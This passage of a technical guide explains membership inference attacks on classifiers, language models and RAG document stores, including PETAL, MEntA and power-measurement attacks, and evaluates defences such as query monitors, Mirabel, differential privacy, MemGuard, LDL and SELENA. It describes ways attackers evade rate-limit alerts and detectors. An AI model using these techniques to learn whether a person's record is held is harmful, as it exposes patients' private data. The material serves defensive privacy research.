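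Elastic chose to count calls because the prompts and answers in a membership inference attack can look harmless, so content filters miss the attack. It warns that a fixed threshold "only catches the loud variant". Attackers can avoid an alert by sending queries slowly or using several sets of credentials. Elastic therefore advises security staff to treat an alert as supporting evidence and to compare the number of calls with that user's normal rate. It considers statistical models of each user's usual call rate and of the answers they receive necessary for reliable detection.

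An alert set at 500 calls an hour would miss an attacker who stays just below that limit, which still allows almost 12,000 calls a day. If the service returns token probabilities, a single call can be enough to test a text for membership. The alert might also go off on any busy morning for a hospital chatbot that sends all its users' questions through one program, because its users would look like a single caller.

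The US non-profit MITRE publishes ATLAS (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that is now at version 2026.07. According to PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy, ATLAS lists three countermeasures to membership inference: logging model use, returning less detailed output and limiting the number of queries. ATLAS also recommends query limits against the repeated searches that evasion attackers use, so an operator can justify one limit as a defence against both attacks.

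*Input threats*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends logging inputs and outputs with the date, time and user. An operator can search this log for suspicious series of queries, which the guide lists separately from unusual single inputs. The guide adds that limits and monitoring may not help if the attacker can work on the same model or a similar one elsewhere, as in YOQO and OSLO.

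MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report*, which builds on NIST standards, says organisations should choose security controls according to the risk that an AI component adds. For membership inference, that risk depends partly on how many people the attacker wants to test. A query limit slows down an attacker checking a whole city against a clinic's model, but has little effect on one testing only Alice.

### A text sent piece by piece

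PETAL, the label-only attack on language models, needs many more queries per text than an attack that reads token probabilities. The attacker sends the beginning of the text, compares the model's next token with the real one, and repeats this with slightly longer beginnings. For the sentence "Alice was admitted with chest pain", the model would first receive "Alice", then "Alice was", then "Alice was admitted".

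The attacker uses only the first token of each answer because an early mistake affects everything that follows. If the model continues "Alice was" with "born", the rest of its answer will be about her birth, even if the real sentence was in its training data. The attacker measures how closeness in meaning relates to probability on an open model, then uses that relationship to estimate probabilities for the target. The relationship was similar in the four open models the researchers compared, so the open model doesn't need to closely resemble the target.

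A text of n tokens takes n − 1 queries, which together contain

n(n − 1) / 2 input tokens

For a passage of 128 tokens, that is 127 queries and 8,128 input tokens. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* puts the price of testing such a passage on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct at $0.003, using a reduced number of queries. The attacker can save queries by estimating probabilities for only part of the text. Against the open model Pythia, this lowered the AUC only gradually:

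| Share of tokens estimated | AUC, Wikipedia texts split by date | AUC, texts from the model's own training and test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 25% | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Both sets of results warrant caution. The Wikipedia test has the flaw that the word-count classifier exposed. The average of 0.67 in the last column covers a wide range, from 0.54 on general web pages to 0.87 on code from GitHub. PETAL's AUCs of 0.67 on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and 0.61 on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash again come from texts split by date.

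The attack was more successful on a model fine-tuned on medical conversations, where it found 20.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. An attack that used the real token probabilities found slightly fewer, 19.2%. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records therefore can't rely on hiding the probabilities to prevent membership inference.

The PETAL paper does not test the attack against a query monitor, but its queries should be easy to recognise. Each query repeats the previous one and adds a token, so an operator could check whether a user's queries keep extending one another. Autocomplete tools would probably cause the most false alarms, because they also send a growing text as the user types.

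Elastic's rule is less suited to this pattern. An attacker who tests 128-token passages would reach 500 calls during the fourth passage tested within an hour, and an attacker with only one passage to test would stop at 127 calls.

### Is a document in the store?

Many organisations use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead of training a language model on their documents. A search program called a retriever fetches documents from a separate store, and the model uses them to answer the user's question. The retriever converts the question and every document into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then picks the few documents whose embeddings are most similar to the question's.

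In an attack on a document store, the attacker wants to know whether the store contains a particular document. If a hospital's chatbot retrieves from patient records, finding out that Alice's record is in the store reveals that she is a patient. The hospital can end this leak by deleting the record from the store, whereas removing its influence from a trained model is much harder.

A document store also tends to leak more than training data does. A language model may have been trained on a text only once, among billions of others, but a RAG system adds the retrieved document directly to the model's prompt.

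Some attacks make requests that look unusual, such as asking the system to continue half of a document or fill in blanked-out words. The interrogation attack (Naseh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses about 30 natural-sounding questions that are hard to answer without the document. *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, May 2026) introduced MEntA, which uses only five. Its questions are open-ended, so each answer contains more information, and a separate model checks whether the document supports the answers.

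Nguyen and colleagues tested both attacks on three public collections of medical and scientific documents. They allowed the interrogation attack only five questions as well, which puts it at a disadvantage. These are the results with Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters:

| Collection | Interrogation attack, AUC | MEntA, AUC | Members MEntA found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 0.756 | 0.989 | 78.4% |
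| SCIDOCS | 0.915 | 0.991 | 90.6% |
| TREC-COVID | 0.816 | 0.893 | 70.9% |

At MEntA's rates on NFCorpus, about 90% of the documents it flagged would be in the store if one candidate in ten were. MEntA was weaker against a smaller, 2-billion-parameter model, but still found 31% to 34% of members. By comparison, LiRA's AUC against language models' training data stayed below 0.7 in the main test by Hayes and colleagues.

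The retrieved documents caused the leak. When the researchers switched off retrieval on a third model and asked the same questions, MEntA's AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.52, about the same as guessing.

Testing 1,000 documents with MEntA would cost about $0.22 at the prices Nguyen and colleagues used for Phi-4, compared with $3.37 for the full interrogation attack. At five questions per document, an attacker could test almost 2,400 documents a day without reaching Elastic's limit.

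### Comparing a question with the stored documents

The detectors described so far compare a query with earlier queries or count queries. Mirabel, the detector in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025), instead compares each query with the documents in the store and looks for a question that is unusually close to a single document. It can therefore react to the attacker's first question, and spreading questions over several days or accounts doesn't help the attacker.

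The retriever already calculates how similar the question is to each document, so Mirabel needs little extra computation. It sets the highest similarity aside, then calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the others. It flags the question if the highest similarity exceeds

threshold = μ + σ × √(2 ln n) + c × σ / √(2 ln n)

where n is the number of documents in the store. The first two terms estimate how high the largest of n similarities would normally be, since a larger store is more likely to contain a close match by chance. The last term adds a safety margin. It comes from the Gumbel distribution, which describes how the largest value in a big sample varies. Choi and colleagues aim for a false positive rate of 5%, which makes c about 2.97.

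Suppose a store holds 10,000 documents, and their similarities to a question have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The square root is then 4.29, so

threshold = 0.40 + 0.05 × 4.29 + 2.97 × 0.05 / 4.29 = 0.65

A general question about asthma whose closest document has a similarity of 0.60 would pass. A question full of details from Alice's record might have a similarity of 0.85 to that record, and Mirabel would flag it. The threshold rises only slowly as the store grows, from about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean with 1,000 documents to about 5.4 with 100,000.

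If Alice's record is not in the store, the same question has no such close match, and Mirabel usually lets it through. This is intentional, because the system has no record of hers to reveal.

#### Why hide the document?

A refusal would reveal that Alice's record is in the store, just as refusing queries that match a training record would reveal that the model was trained on it. Choi and colleagues also point out that attackers can learn from refusals how to get past a filter.

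Mirabel therefore removes the closest document from the search results and lets the model answer from the next best ones. The attacker should then get the same kind of answer as if Alice's record had never been in the store. MIAShield protects classifiers in a similar way.

However, Mirabel hides only one document per question. If the store also holds a discharge letter that repeats most of Alice's record, the model could still answer from the letter. Choi and colleagues did not report testing near-copies, which are common in medical files.

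### A language model as a filter

An operator can also ask a second language model whether each question looks natural or seems designed to probe the system. Choi and colleagues compared Mirabel with such a filter, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows the range across the three collections, counting only attack questions about documents in the store.

| Questions | Flagged by GPT-4o filter | Flagged by Mirabel |
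|---|---|---|
| Attack: continue the document | 96% to 97% | 94% to 100% |
| Attack: fill in missing words | 98% to 100% | 96% to 100% |
| Interrogation attack | 0% to 2% | 62% to 90% |
| Ordinary questions | 0% to 8% | 0% to 26% |

The figures for ordinary questions are calculated from the precision and recall that Choi and colleagues published. The filter recognised strange requests but missed almost all of the interrogation attack's questions, because an ordinary user could have asked any of them. Mirabel did much better on them because it does not depend on how natural they sound.

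Mirabel missed the most interrogation questions on TREC-COVID, but counting the misses overstates the damage. Choi and colleagues explain that a question escapes detection when it is not especially close to the target document. Such a question is often too general to reveal much, so the attack tends to fail.

### Adding noise to the answers

Differential privacy offers another way to protect a document store. In differentially private retrieval, the system adds randomness to its answers so that no single document can change them much. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the limit. For any possible answer,

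probability with Alice's record in the store ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same holds with the two cases exchanged. A smaller ε gives more protection. If members and non-members are equally common, no attacker can be right more often than

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

This limit is 52% for an ε of 0.1 and 88% for an ε of 2.

Each answer weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. In their test of DP-RAG, Choi and colleagues divided a total ε of 2 among 20 interrogation questions, at 0.1 each. A busy chatbot with the same limit could reach it within minutes, and would then have to stop answering from the protected documents or accept a weaker guarantee.

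The next table shows how often each attack was right, averaged over the three collections, where guessing gives 50%.

| Attack | No defence | Mirabel | DP-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the document | 64% | 52% | 51% |
| Fill in missing words | 87% | 59% | 52% |
| Interrogation | 85% | 53% | 67% |

DP-RAG did best against the two attacks with unusual requests, while Mirabel did best against the interrogation attack. On SCIDOCS, the interrogation attack was still right 79% of the time against DP-RAG. A system could leak this much and still meet its guarantee, since the limit for an ε of 2 is 88%. The version Choi and colleagues tested protected only the writing of the answer, not the choice of documents.

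The noise made DP-RAG's answers far less useful. Choi and colleagues asked each system 200 general-knowledge questions from each of two standard sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with Wikipedia as the document store. These are the results when the system retrieved five documents:

| Questions | Correct answers, no defence | With Mirabel | With DP-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 27.2% | 25.3% | 3.0% |
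| TriviaQA | 73.0% | 70.0% | 25.5% |

Mirabel seems to reduce accuracy very little here, but general-knowledge questions are a lenient test. On Natural Questions, the undefended system answered 27.2% of questions correctly even though the retrieved documents contained the answer only 22.2% of the time, so the model must have known some answers from its training. With Mirabel, the share of searches that returned the answer fell by almost a quarter, to 17.2%. A model can't make up for a missing patient record from memory, as it can for a missing Wikipedia passage.

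Nguyen and colleagues also tested noisy answers against MEntA, with an ε of 0.1. The noise reduced the interrogation attack to roughly the level of guessing, but MEntA's AUC fell only from 0.989 to 0.913 on NFCorpus and stayed at 0.836 or higher on the other two collections. The interrogation attack needs a clear "yes" or "no", which a little noise can destroy, whereas MEntA can still use a garbled sentence if part of its meaning remains.

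These results do not show that MEntA defeats differential privacy, because the noise in this test cannot have guaranteed an ε of 0.1 for each complete answer. With that guarantee, five answers would have had a total ε of 0.5, and no attack could have had an AUC above 0.62. The noise may have covered each token separately, or left the choice of documents unprotected as in Choi and colleagues' test.

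### How many ordinary questions look like attacks?

Nguyen and colleagues also ran Mirabel and a language-model filter, this one based on GPT-4.1 nano, on MEntA's questions and on ordinary ones. The ordinary questions came with each document collection and are often about something that only a few of its documents discuss.

| Collection | Mirabel: MEntA questions flagged | Mirabel: ordinary questions flagged | Filter: MEntA questions flagged | Filter: ordinary questions flagged |
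|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 73.8% | 59.6% | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| SCIDOCS | 99.1% | 88.1% | 26.3% | 15.1% |
| TREC-COVID | 45.4% | 51.8% | 5.8% | 7.6% |

On TREC-COVID, both detectors flagged ordinary questions more often than attacks. On SCIDOCS, Mirabel caught nearly every attack but also flagged 88.1% of ordinary questions. A service using it would hide the best match for each of those questions.

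This happens because Mirabel's threshold assumes that an ordinary question's similarities to all the documents, including the closest one, follow a normal curve. It treats the closest document as an unrelated one that happens to score highest. But people use a search system because they expect it to contain something relevant, and a well-phrased question about a specific topic should be much closer to the right document than to the rest. A statistical test by Choi and colleagues found no clear departure from a normal curve for ordinary questions, but their detector still flagged about a quarter of them on two of the three collections, five times the 5% it was designed for.

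Nguyen and colleagues attribute the earlier study's lower false positive rates to its use of Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Those questions are not tied to particular documents in a specialised collection, so they are less likely to have one document that stands out as a match. This explains why Mirabel appeared to do so little harm in the test with Wikipedia.

It does not explain the whole difference, because Choi and colleagues also tested detection with questions from the same three specialised collections:

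| Collection | Ordinary questions flagged, Choi and colleagues | Ordinary questions flagged, Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | About 25% of 323 | 59.6% |
| SCIDOCS | About 26% of 500 | 88.1% |
| TREC-COVID | 0% of 50 | 51.8% |

The samples differed, since Nguyen and colleagues drew 1,000 ordinary questions for each collection, but chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Even for TREC-COVID, seeing no alarms among 50 questions would be very surprising if the true rate were above about 6%.

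The embedding model is a more likely cause, because the two teams used different ones and the model determines how far the best match stands out from the other documents. The detection rates for attacks also differed. Choi and colleagues found that Mirabel flagged at least 96% of the questions that ask the system to fill in missing words, while Nguyen and colleagues found only 45% to 59%. If Nguyen and colleagues' sample included questions about documents outside the store, which Mirabel is not meant to flag, that would explain some of the gap. So operators should measure both rates on their own documents, with their own embedding model and real users' questions.

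After a false alarm, Mirabel lets the query through but hides the document the user was most likely looking for. If a doctor asks about Alice's allergies, her record should be by far the closest match, so Mirabel would hide it. The model might then answer from another patient's record or reply that it doesn't know. Choi and colleagues expect ordinary questions to draw on several documents, so that losing one matters little. That assumption is reasonable for a library of medical articles but not for a system that looks up individual patients.

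The hospital could restrict such a system's search to records the user already has permission to see. The doctor would get Alice's record, but an outsider's questions would never retrieve it. A public chatbot that uses past patients' records to advise new ones can't apply this rule, because its users have no right to see the records it depends on.

### Watching a whole conversation

Nguyen and colleagues suggest monitoring how often the same document is retrieved during a conversation. If a user's questions retrieve it repeatedly within a short time, the system could ask for stronger proof of identity, give shorter and less specific answers, or temporarily refuse to answer. They expect this to reduce false alarms, but they have not tested it and do not consider it a complete solution.

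MEntA's five questions about one document would form a visible cluster, but so would five questions from a doctor preparing for Alice's appointment. A system that refuses only after retrieving the same document several times also reveals that it has such a document. Mirabel avoids this leak by hiding documents without telling the user. Asking every user to prove their identity at the start of a conversation would also avoid it.

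Chat agents with long-term memory raise the same issue, because they save notes about earlier conversations and retrieve them when they seem relevant, much as a system retrieves documents from a document store. If several people share an agent, one of them could ask questions to find out whether it holds a note about another person's illness. Mirabel could compare those questions with the saved notes, but it would probably raise many false alarms, because people often ask an agent to recall one thing they told it, and such a request should closely match a single note. Giving each user a separate memory would prevent others from testing it through their own conversations.

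## How much does hiding or altering the model's output help?

An operator who cannot recognise a membership query can still make every answer less informative. Some defences do this by hiding part of the model's output or altering it. They need no retraining, so a hospital could add one to a model it already runs.

### Fewer scores, or rounder ones

The mildest step is to return only the highest score instead of a score for every class. This hides little from a strong attacker, because LiRA and the loss threshold use only the probability of the record's correct class, which is the highest score whenever the model classifies the record correctly. *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared nine attacks on image classifiers. The best attack used every score and also checked whether the prediction was correct, while the weakest used only that check. An attack that used only the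 top three scores fell between them.

Rounding the scores can help even less. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) tested an attacker who rounds each score to one decimal place. This attacker has the same information as one who receives scores the operator has already rounded.

| Data | Attack accuracy, full scores | Attack accuracy, rounded scores |
|---|---|---|
| Places people visited | 73.0% | 72.9% |
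| Texas hospital records | 68.9% | 69.2% |
| Tissue images from cancer patients | 62.9% | 63.0% |

These models were heavily overfitted, with test accuracy 27 to 48 percentage points below training accuracy, so even a coarse signal was enough. Rounding might do more against LiRA, which relies on small differences between scores close to 1. For example, 0.98 and 0.998 both round to 1.0. The test predates LiRA, so it did not measure this effect.

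Returning only the label stops LiRA, but an attacker can switch to a label-only attack. Hiding the confidence scores also means the hospital's doctors can no longer tell a prediction of 0.98 from one of 0.55.

### MemGuard: misleading the attacker's classifier

MemGuard, the defence that Jia and colleagues designed, still returns the target model's scores but alters them. Many attackers feed a target's scores into a classifier that sorts records into members and non-members. Evasion attacks can fool this classifier, so the operator uses MemGuard to carry out an evasion attack against it, altering the scores to mislead the classifier.

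The operator doesn't know which classifier the attacker uses, and therefore trains a substitute on the scores of known members and non-members. A change that misleads one classifier often misleads another, as in transfer-based evasion. For each query, MemGuard then takes these steps:

1. The target model calculates its scores.
2. The substitute classifier estimates from them how likely the record is to be a member.
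3. MemGuard searches for the smallest change to the scores that brings this estimate to 50%. The top class must stay on top, and the scores must still add up to 1.
4. MemGuard applies the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a budget.

The target is 50% because, if the defence pushed the classifier towards the wrong answer, an attacker who knew this could reverse each result.

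Distortion here means the sum of the changes to all the scores, ignoring their signs. If the change found in step 3 has a distortion of d, then

probability of applying the change = budget / d, or 1 if the budget exceeds d

Suppose the model gives Alice a score of 0.92 for "will return to hospital" and 0.08 for "will not", and the substitute classifier estimates a 90% chance that she is a member. The smallest change that lowers this estimate to 50% gives scores of 0.52 and 0.48, a distortion of 0.8. With a budget of 0.4, MemGuard applies the change half the time, and the classifier's estimate averages 70%. With a budget of 0.8, it always applies the change.

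If MemGuard chose at random again for every query, an attacker could send Alice's record many times, see both sets of scores, and work out from their frequencies which set was real. MemGuard therefore bases its choice on a hash of the rounded query, so the same record always gets the same answer. Because of the rounding, a tiny change to the record usually doesn't affect the choice.

MemGuard made every attack that Jia and colleagues tried no better than guessing, with a budget of about 0.8 on the location data and about 0.7 on the tissue images. The attacks included one whose classifier was trained on scores altered by MemGuard and one that used a different type of classifier from the operator's.

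However, a distortion of 0.8 is large. Alice's doctor would still see the right label, but with a score of 0.52 instead of 0.92. A hospital that offers extra care to patients with a score above 0.8 would not offer it to Alice.

### Why label-only attacks undo MemGuard

MemGuard never changes a label. This protects the model's accuracy, but it also leaves the decision boundary exactly where it was, so a label-only attacker notices no difference. Li and Zhang measured the AUC of four attacks with and without MemGuard:

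| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MemGuard | Faces, no defence | Faces, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based | 0.866 | 0.515 | 0.755 | 0.513 |
| Gap | 0.705 | 0.705 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Transfer | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.666 | 0.666 |
| Boundary | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.862 | 0.862 |

The attacker may not even need a boundary search. Going by the training and test accuracies that Jia and colleagues report, the gap attack would be right about 70% of the time on their location model, 74% on the hospital records and 64% on the tissue images. On the last two, that is slightly better than the score-based attack in the rounding test did with no defence. MemGuard therefore reduces the attacks that Jia and colleagues tested to guessing, but not an attack that sends one query and checks whether the label is correct.

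He et al. rate MemGuard's protection as medium, with no loss of utility. Two of their nine attacks use only labels, so MemGuard cannot affect them.

### Newer ways to add noise

Adding noise is still a widely used defence, according to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Recent work mostly concerns how much noise to add, and where. An earlier defence, HAMP, makes the model itself less overconfident and replaces the scores in every answer with low-confidence ones, while keeping the label. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) criticises HAMP's change to the scores for treating all queries alike, and instead varies the noise from query to query.

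*Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025) proposes a defence for models that look for security flaws in program code. It limits extreme loss values and adds noise to the loss and to the model's raw scores before the system returns or logs them. Logs are easy to overlook, but an operator who hides scores from users and then publishes each record's loss in an evaluation report gives an attacker the same information.

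A defence that alters only the scores and keeps every label has MemGuard's weakness. If the defence adds fresh random noise to each answer, an attacker can also repeat a query and average the answers, which reduces the noise to a tenth after 100 queries. An operator who relies on such noise should also look for repeated queries, which a stateful detector can easily spot.

### LDL: averaging over noisy copies

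A defence has to change some labels to interfere with a boundary search. *LDL* (Rajabi, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2022) does this with a technique from research on resisting evasion. It makes many copies of each query with random noise added, runs the model on each copy, averages the raw scores and returns the class with the highest average. A small change to the query hardly affects this average, so the label should stay the same throughout a small region around the record. An attacker then has to make larger changes to flip the label, for members and non-members alike, and the two become harder to tell apart.

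LDL cannot work for every record, since the label has to change somewhere. It can help only where the model's decision boundary is uneven, as it often is in an overfitted neural network. In logistic regression, the raw score is a weighted sum of the features, so the noise averages out and the boundary does not move.

Rajabi and colleagues ran the HopSkipJump boundary attack on four sets of images. With LDL, an attacker who knew each image's correct class did about as well as the gap attack, while the accuracy of an attacker who didn't know it fell to about 50%. The result for the attacker who knew the class matters more in practice, because most attacks assume that knowledge.

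More noise protects better but makes the model less accurate, especially on the traffic signs and faces. On a CIFAR-10 model trained on 2,000 images, a little noise made the attack less successful without reducing the model's accuracy. Tripling the noise weakened the attack further but also reduced the model's accuracy.

LDL did much worse on tabular data, where it adds noise by flipping yes-or-no features. The last column of this table is calculated from the two accuracy columns with the formula for the gap attack.

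| Data | Defence | Accuracy on members | Accuracy on non-members | Success of the attack tested | Success of the gap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | None | 100% | 65.5% | 85.8% | 67.3% |
| Shopping | LDL | 59% | 13.5% | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Location | None | 100% | 55.0% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Location | LDL, less noise | 100% | 30.0% | 91.3% | 85.0% |
| Location | LDL, more noise | 98.5% | 15.5% | 80.3% | 91.5% |
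| Texas hospital | None | 100% | 54.5% | 83.5% | 72.8% |
| Texas hospital | LDL, less noise | 54.5% | 26.5% | 69.5% | 64.0% |
| Texas hospital | LDL, more noise | 36.0% | 17.0% | 62.0% | 59.5% |

On the hospital records, the stronger setting reduced the attack's success by 21.5 percentage points, but the model then classified only 17% of new patients correctly, too few for any hospital to use it.

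On the location records, LDL made the simplest attack far more effective. The model still classified noisy copies of its training records correctly, but it could no longer do so for most other people's records. The accuracy gap between the two groups grew from 45 to 83 percentage points, so an attacker who only checked whether the label was correct would be right about membership 91.5% of the time. This attack takes one query per record and is more accurate than the more elaborate attack in the test.

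Rajabi and colleagues acknowledge that LDL offers no formal guarantee. They fitted two curves to their results to describe how much of an attacker's advantage the noise removes. At a noise variance of 0.02, a setting they used in several tests, one curve gives 9% and the other 35%.

LDL is also slower to run than the label "light weight" suggests. It avoids retraining but runs the model once for every noisy copy of a query. Wu and colleagues tested it with 200 copies per query, so each answer took about 200 times as much computation.

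### Do these defences stop a one-query attack?

Wu and colleagues tested YOQO and the boundary attack against MemGuard and LDL, on a CIFAR-10 model trained on 2,500 images. Without a defence, both attacks were right about 80% of the time. MemGuard had a negligible effect on YOQO. LDL made the boundary and gap attacks much less accurate in most cases, while YOQO's accuracy remained "high and stable". They plot the results with defences but don't give exact figures.

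"You Only Query Once" suggests that YOQO resists LDL because the attack depends less on exact distances. If most of LDL's noisy copies fall in the same improvement area as the attacker's altered copy, their average still gives the revealing label.

LDL therefore works best against the boundary search, which query detectors such as Blacklight and PrivMon catch with few false alarms. It does little against YOQO, which those detectors also miss because they have to compare queries and YOQO sends only one. An operator who already runs such a detector would gain little from adding LDL.

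### Leaks that bypass the output

All these defences depend on outsiders seeing only what the operator returns. If a hospital publishes its model for other hospitals to download, anyone can run it without the step that alters the scores.

The power-measurement attack by Sanjaya and Mishra does not need the output at all. The attacker trains four shadow models, runs them on a second device of the same type and records the power it draws for 16,000 inputs. The attacker uses these recordings to train a membership classifier, then measures the target device while it processes the record in question. This table compares the attack's AUC with those of two attacks that read the model's output, for the simpler of the two kinds of neural network tested and one of the two processors:

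| Data | All scores | Label only | Power only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST handwritten digits | 0.658 | 0.528 | 0.619 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing images | 0.680 | 0.602 | 0.680 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.879 | 0.814 | 0.796 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.945 | 0.896 | 0.907 |

On CINIC-10, the attack using power measurements identified 20% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 17% for the label-only attack and 39% for the attack with all the scores. On MNIST, it identified only 1.4%, barely better than guessing.

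The high CINIC-10 score comes from an extremely overfitted model, which classified 94% of its training images correctly but only 19% of others. Much of the signal in the power measurements came from whether the model had classified the image correctly. When Sanjaya and Mishra used only correctly classified images, the AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.685. The AUC was also low for a better-trained MNIST model, which had 5,000 training images and a gap of 5 percentage points between its accuracy on training images and on others. The attack's AUC on that model was 0.568, the same as for the attack that read all the scores.

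The strongest signal came near the end of the computation, when the processor compares the class scores to choose a label. MemGuard alters the scores only after the model has calculated them, so it would not change the power used in that calculation. Disguising the final comparison would not be enough either, because the attack remained fairly effective without that part of the recording.

Some related attacks do not require physical access to the device. Sanjaya and Mishra cite earlier attacks that inferred membership from computation time, from activity counters in graphics processors, and from energy readings that an ordinary Android app can collect without special permissions. The Android attack, however, works only if the attacker first gets specially made records into the model's training data.

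## How much does changing the training help?

A developer can also change the training so that the weights depend less on any one record. This protects even a model that outsiders can download, but the developer has to retrain the model, and the result is often less accurate.

### Preventing overfitting

The usual measures against overfitting also narrow the gap between members and non-members. Early stopping ends training when the loss on a separate set of records stops falling, before the model learns much about the peculiarities of individual training records. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, which discourages the excess confidence that LiRA exploits. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each step, so the model can't rely on a few units that respond to one patient. LiRA's weaker results against Jebreel and Sánchez's better-trained models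 showed that these measures can help a great deal on average.

Developers can also remove duplicates from the training data. Repeated papers were much easier to detect in Banaei and colleagues' experiment, so deleting the copies should remove much of the risk for repeated records. It does nothing for an unusual patient whose record appears only once, and exact matching misses near-copies, such as two versions of the same discharge letter.

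He and colleagues compared several defences on image classifiers:

| Defence | Protection | Usefulness of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Slightly worse | Slightly lower |
| Adversarial regularisation | Slightly better | Unchanged |
| MixupMMD | Much better | Moderately lower |
| Differentially private training | Much better | Much lower |
| Data augmentation | Much better | Much higher |

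Label smoothing trains the model towards a less extreme answer, such as 0.9 for the correct class instead of 1. MixupMMD trains on blends of two images and penalises differences between the model's outputs on members and on other images. Data augmentation, which trains on shifted or mirrored copies of images, did best overall. It still helped, but less, against an attack that He and colleagues adapted to it.

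### Training against a simulated attacker

In adversarial regularisation, the developer trains a membership classifier alongside the model. The classifier learns to tell the model's outputs on training records from its outputs on a reference set of other records. The model learns to predict correctly and to make the classifier fail at the same time:

total loss = prediction loss − λ × loss of the simulated attacker

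A larger λ gives more weight to privacy. If the model's scores for Alice start to look like a member's, this training pushes them back towards the scores of patients in the reference set. The developer needs this set and cannot use its records for ordinary training. The method also trains the model against one kind of attacker, and later researchers bypassed the defense with other kinds of attack.

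RelaxLoss sets a floor for the training loss without simulating an attacker. When the loss on a batch of records falls below the floor, it adjusts the training to push the loss back up. This keeps the loss on members closer to the loss on non-members.

### Learning from models that never saw the record

SELENA, a defence from *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (2021), trains 25 "teacher" models on overlapping parts of the data, leaving each record out of the training data for ten of them. It then trains a final "student" model to imitate the teachers' answers, a process called distillation. For each record, the student learns only from the ten teachers that were not trained on it.

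Suppose those ten teachers give Alice an average probability of 0.82 for "will return to hospital". The student learns to output 0.82 for her record, much as it would if she had never been in the data, whereas ordinary training would push the output towards 1. MIAShield also leaves out models that trained on the record, but it does so for every query. SELENA does it once, during training, and the hospital then runs a single model. SELENA's reported loss of accuracy was at most 3.9%.

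Data-free distillation goes further by training the student without any real records. A teacher trains on the private images, a generator uses what the teacher has learned to produce synthetic images, and the student trains on the teacher's outputs for those images. Supporters have argued that this is private because the synthetic images look nothing like the originals.

### Testing on the most exposed records

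Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, show that defences like these can pass the usual tests while leaving some people with no protection. Their extreme example is a program that reveals whether one particular person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. If a clinic with 10,000 patients ran such a program on Alice, an attack's average success across all patients would be almost the same as guessing. Adding more patients to the test would bring the average even closer to guessing, even though the program would still reveal whether Alice is in the data.

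Real models have a milder form of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a random half of the data, to measure LiRA's success on each image. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found about 4% of members on average, but it detected the most exposed image in 99.9% of the models trained on it.

Few developers can train 20,000 models, so the proposed shortcut is to plant 500 images that resemble the most exposed ones and train 64 models, each with a random half of the planted images. Each model serves in turn as the target, with the other 63 as the attacker's shadow models. Mislabelled images, the most exposed kind in Carlini and colleagues' tests, work well as planted images for most defences.

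The attack also has to suit the defence. HAMP, for example, hides the model's real confidence scores, so the researchers used a label-only attack that queries 18 shifted and mirrored copies of each image. For self-supervised learning, which learns mostly from unlabelled images, they planted images from a different collection and attacked the part of the model that processes images directly. Some users of self-supervised learning may expect it to protect privacy, although it was not designed as a defence.

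The defences were tuned to keep test accuracy at 88% or more. The table shows the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Ordinary images, standard LiRA | Planted images, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
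| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |

Data-free distillation looked the safest on ordinary images but was the second worst on planted ones. The model in the first row was trained with ordinary measures against overfitting, namely weight decay and shifted and mirrored copies of the images, yet the attack found every planted image.

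SELENA fails because its proof considers each record separately. Suppose the data contains two near-copies of Alice's record, one of them with the wrong outcome. The student is trained on the correct copy using the outputs of teachers that were not trained on that copy, but some of them may have been trained on the wrong one. The student then learns their error, which reveals that the wrong copy was in the data. SELENA's designers expected such pairs to be rare, but Aerni and colleagues found some in CIFAR-10. Without planted duplicates, the attack found 13.8% of mislabelled images. The 52.7% in the table comes from a test in which each image's duplicate was present half the time. When the duplicate was always present, the attack found 99.7%.

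All these tests used one set of small images, and a hospital's data may contain fewer extreme cases than the planted set. But a patient with a rare condition needs to know how the defence performs in such cases. Jebreel and Sánchez's low figures for well-trained models are also averages, so they don't show the risk to that patient.

### Differentially private training

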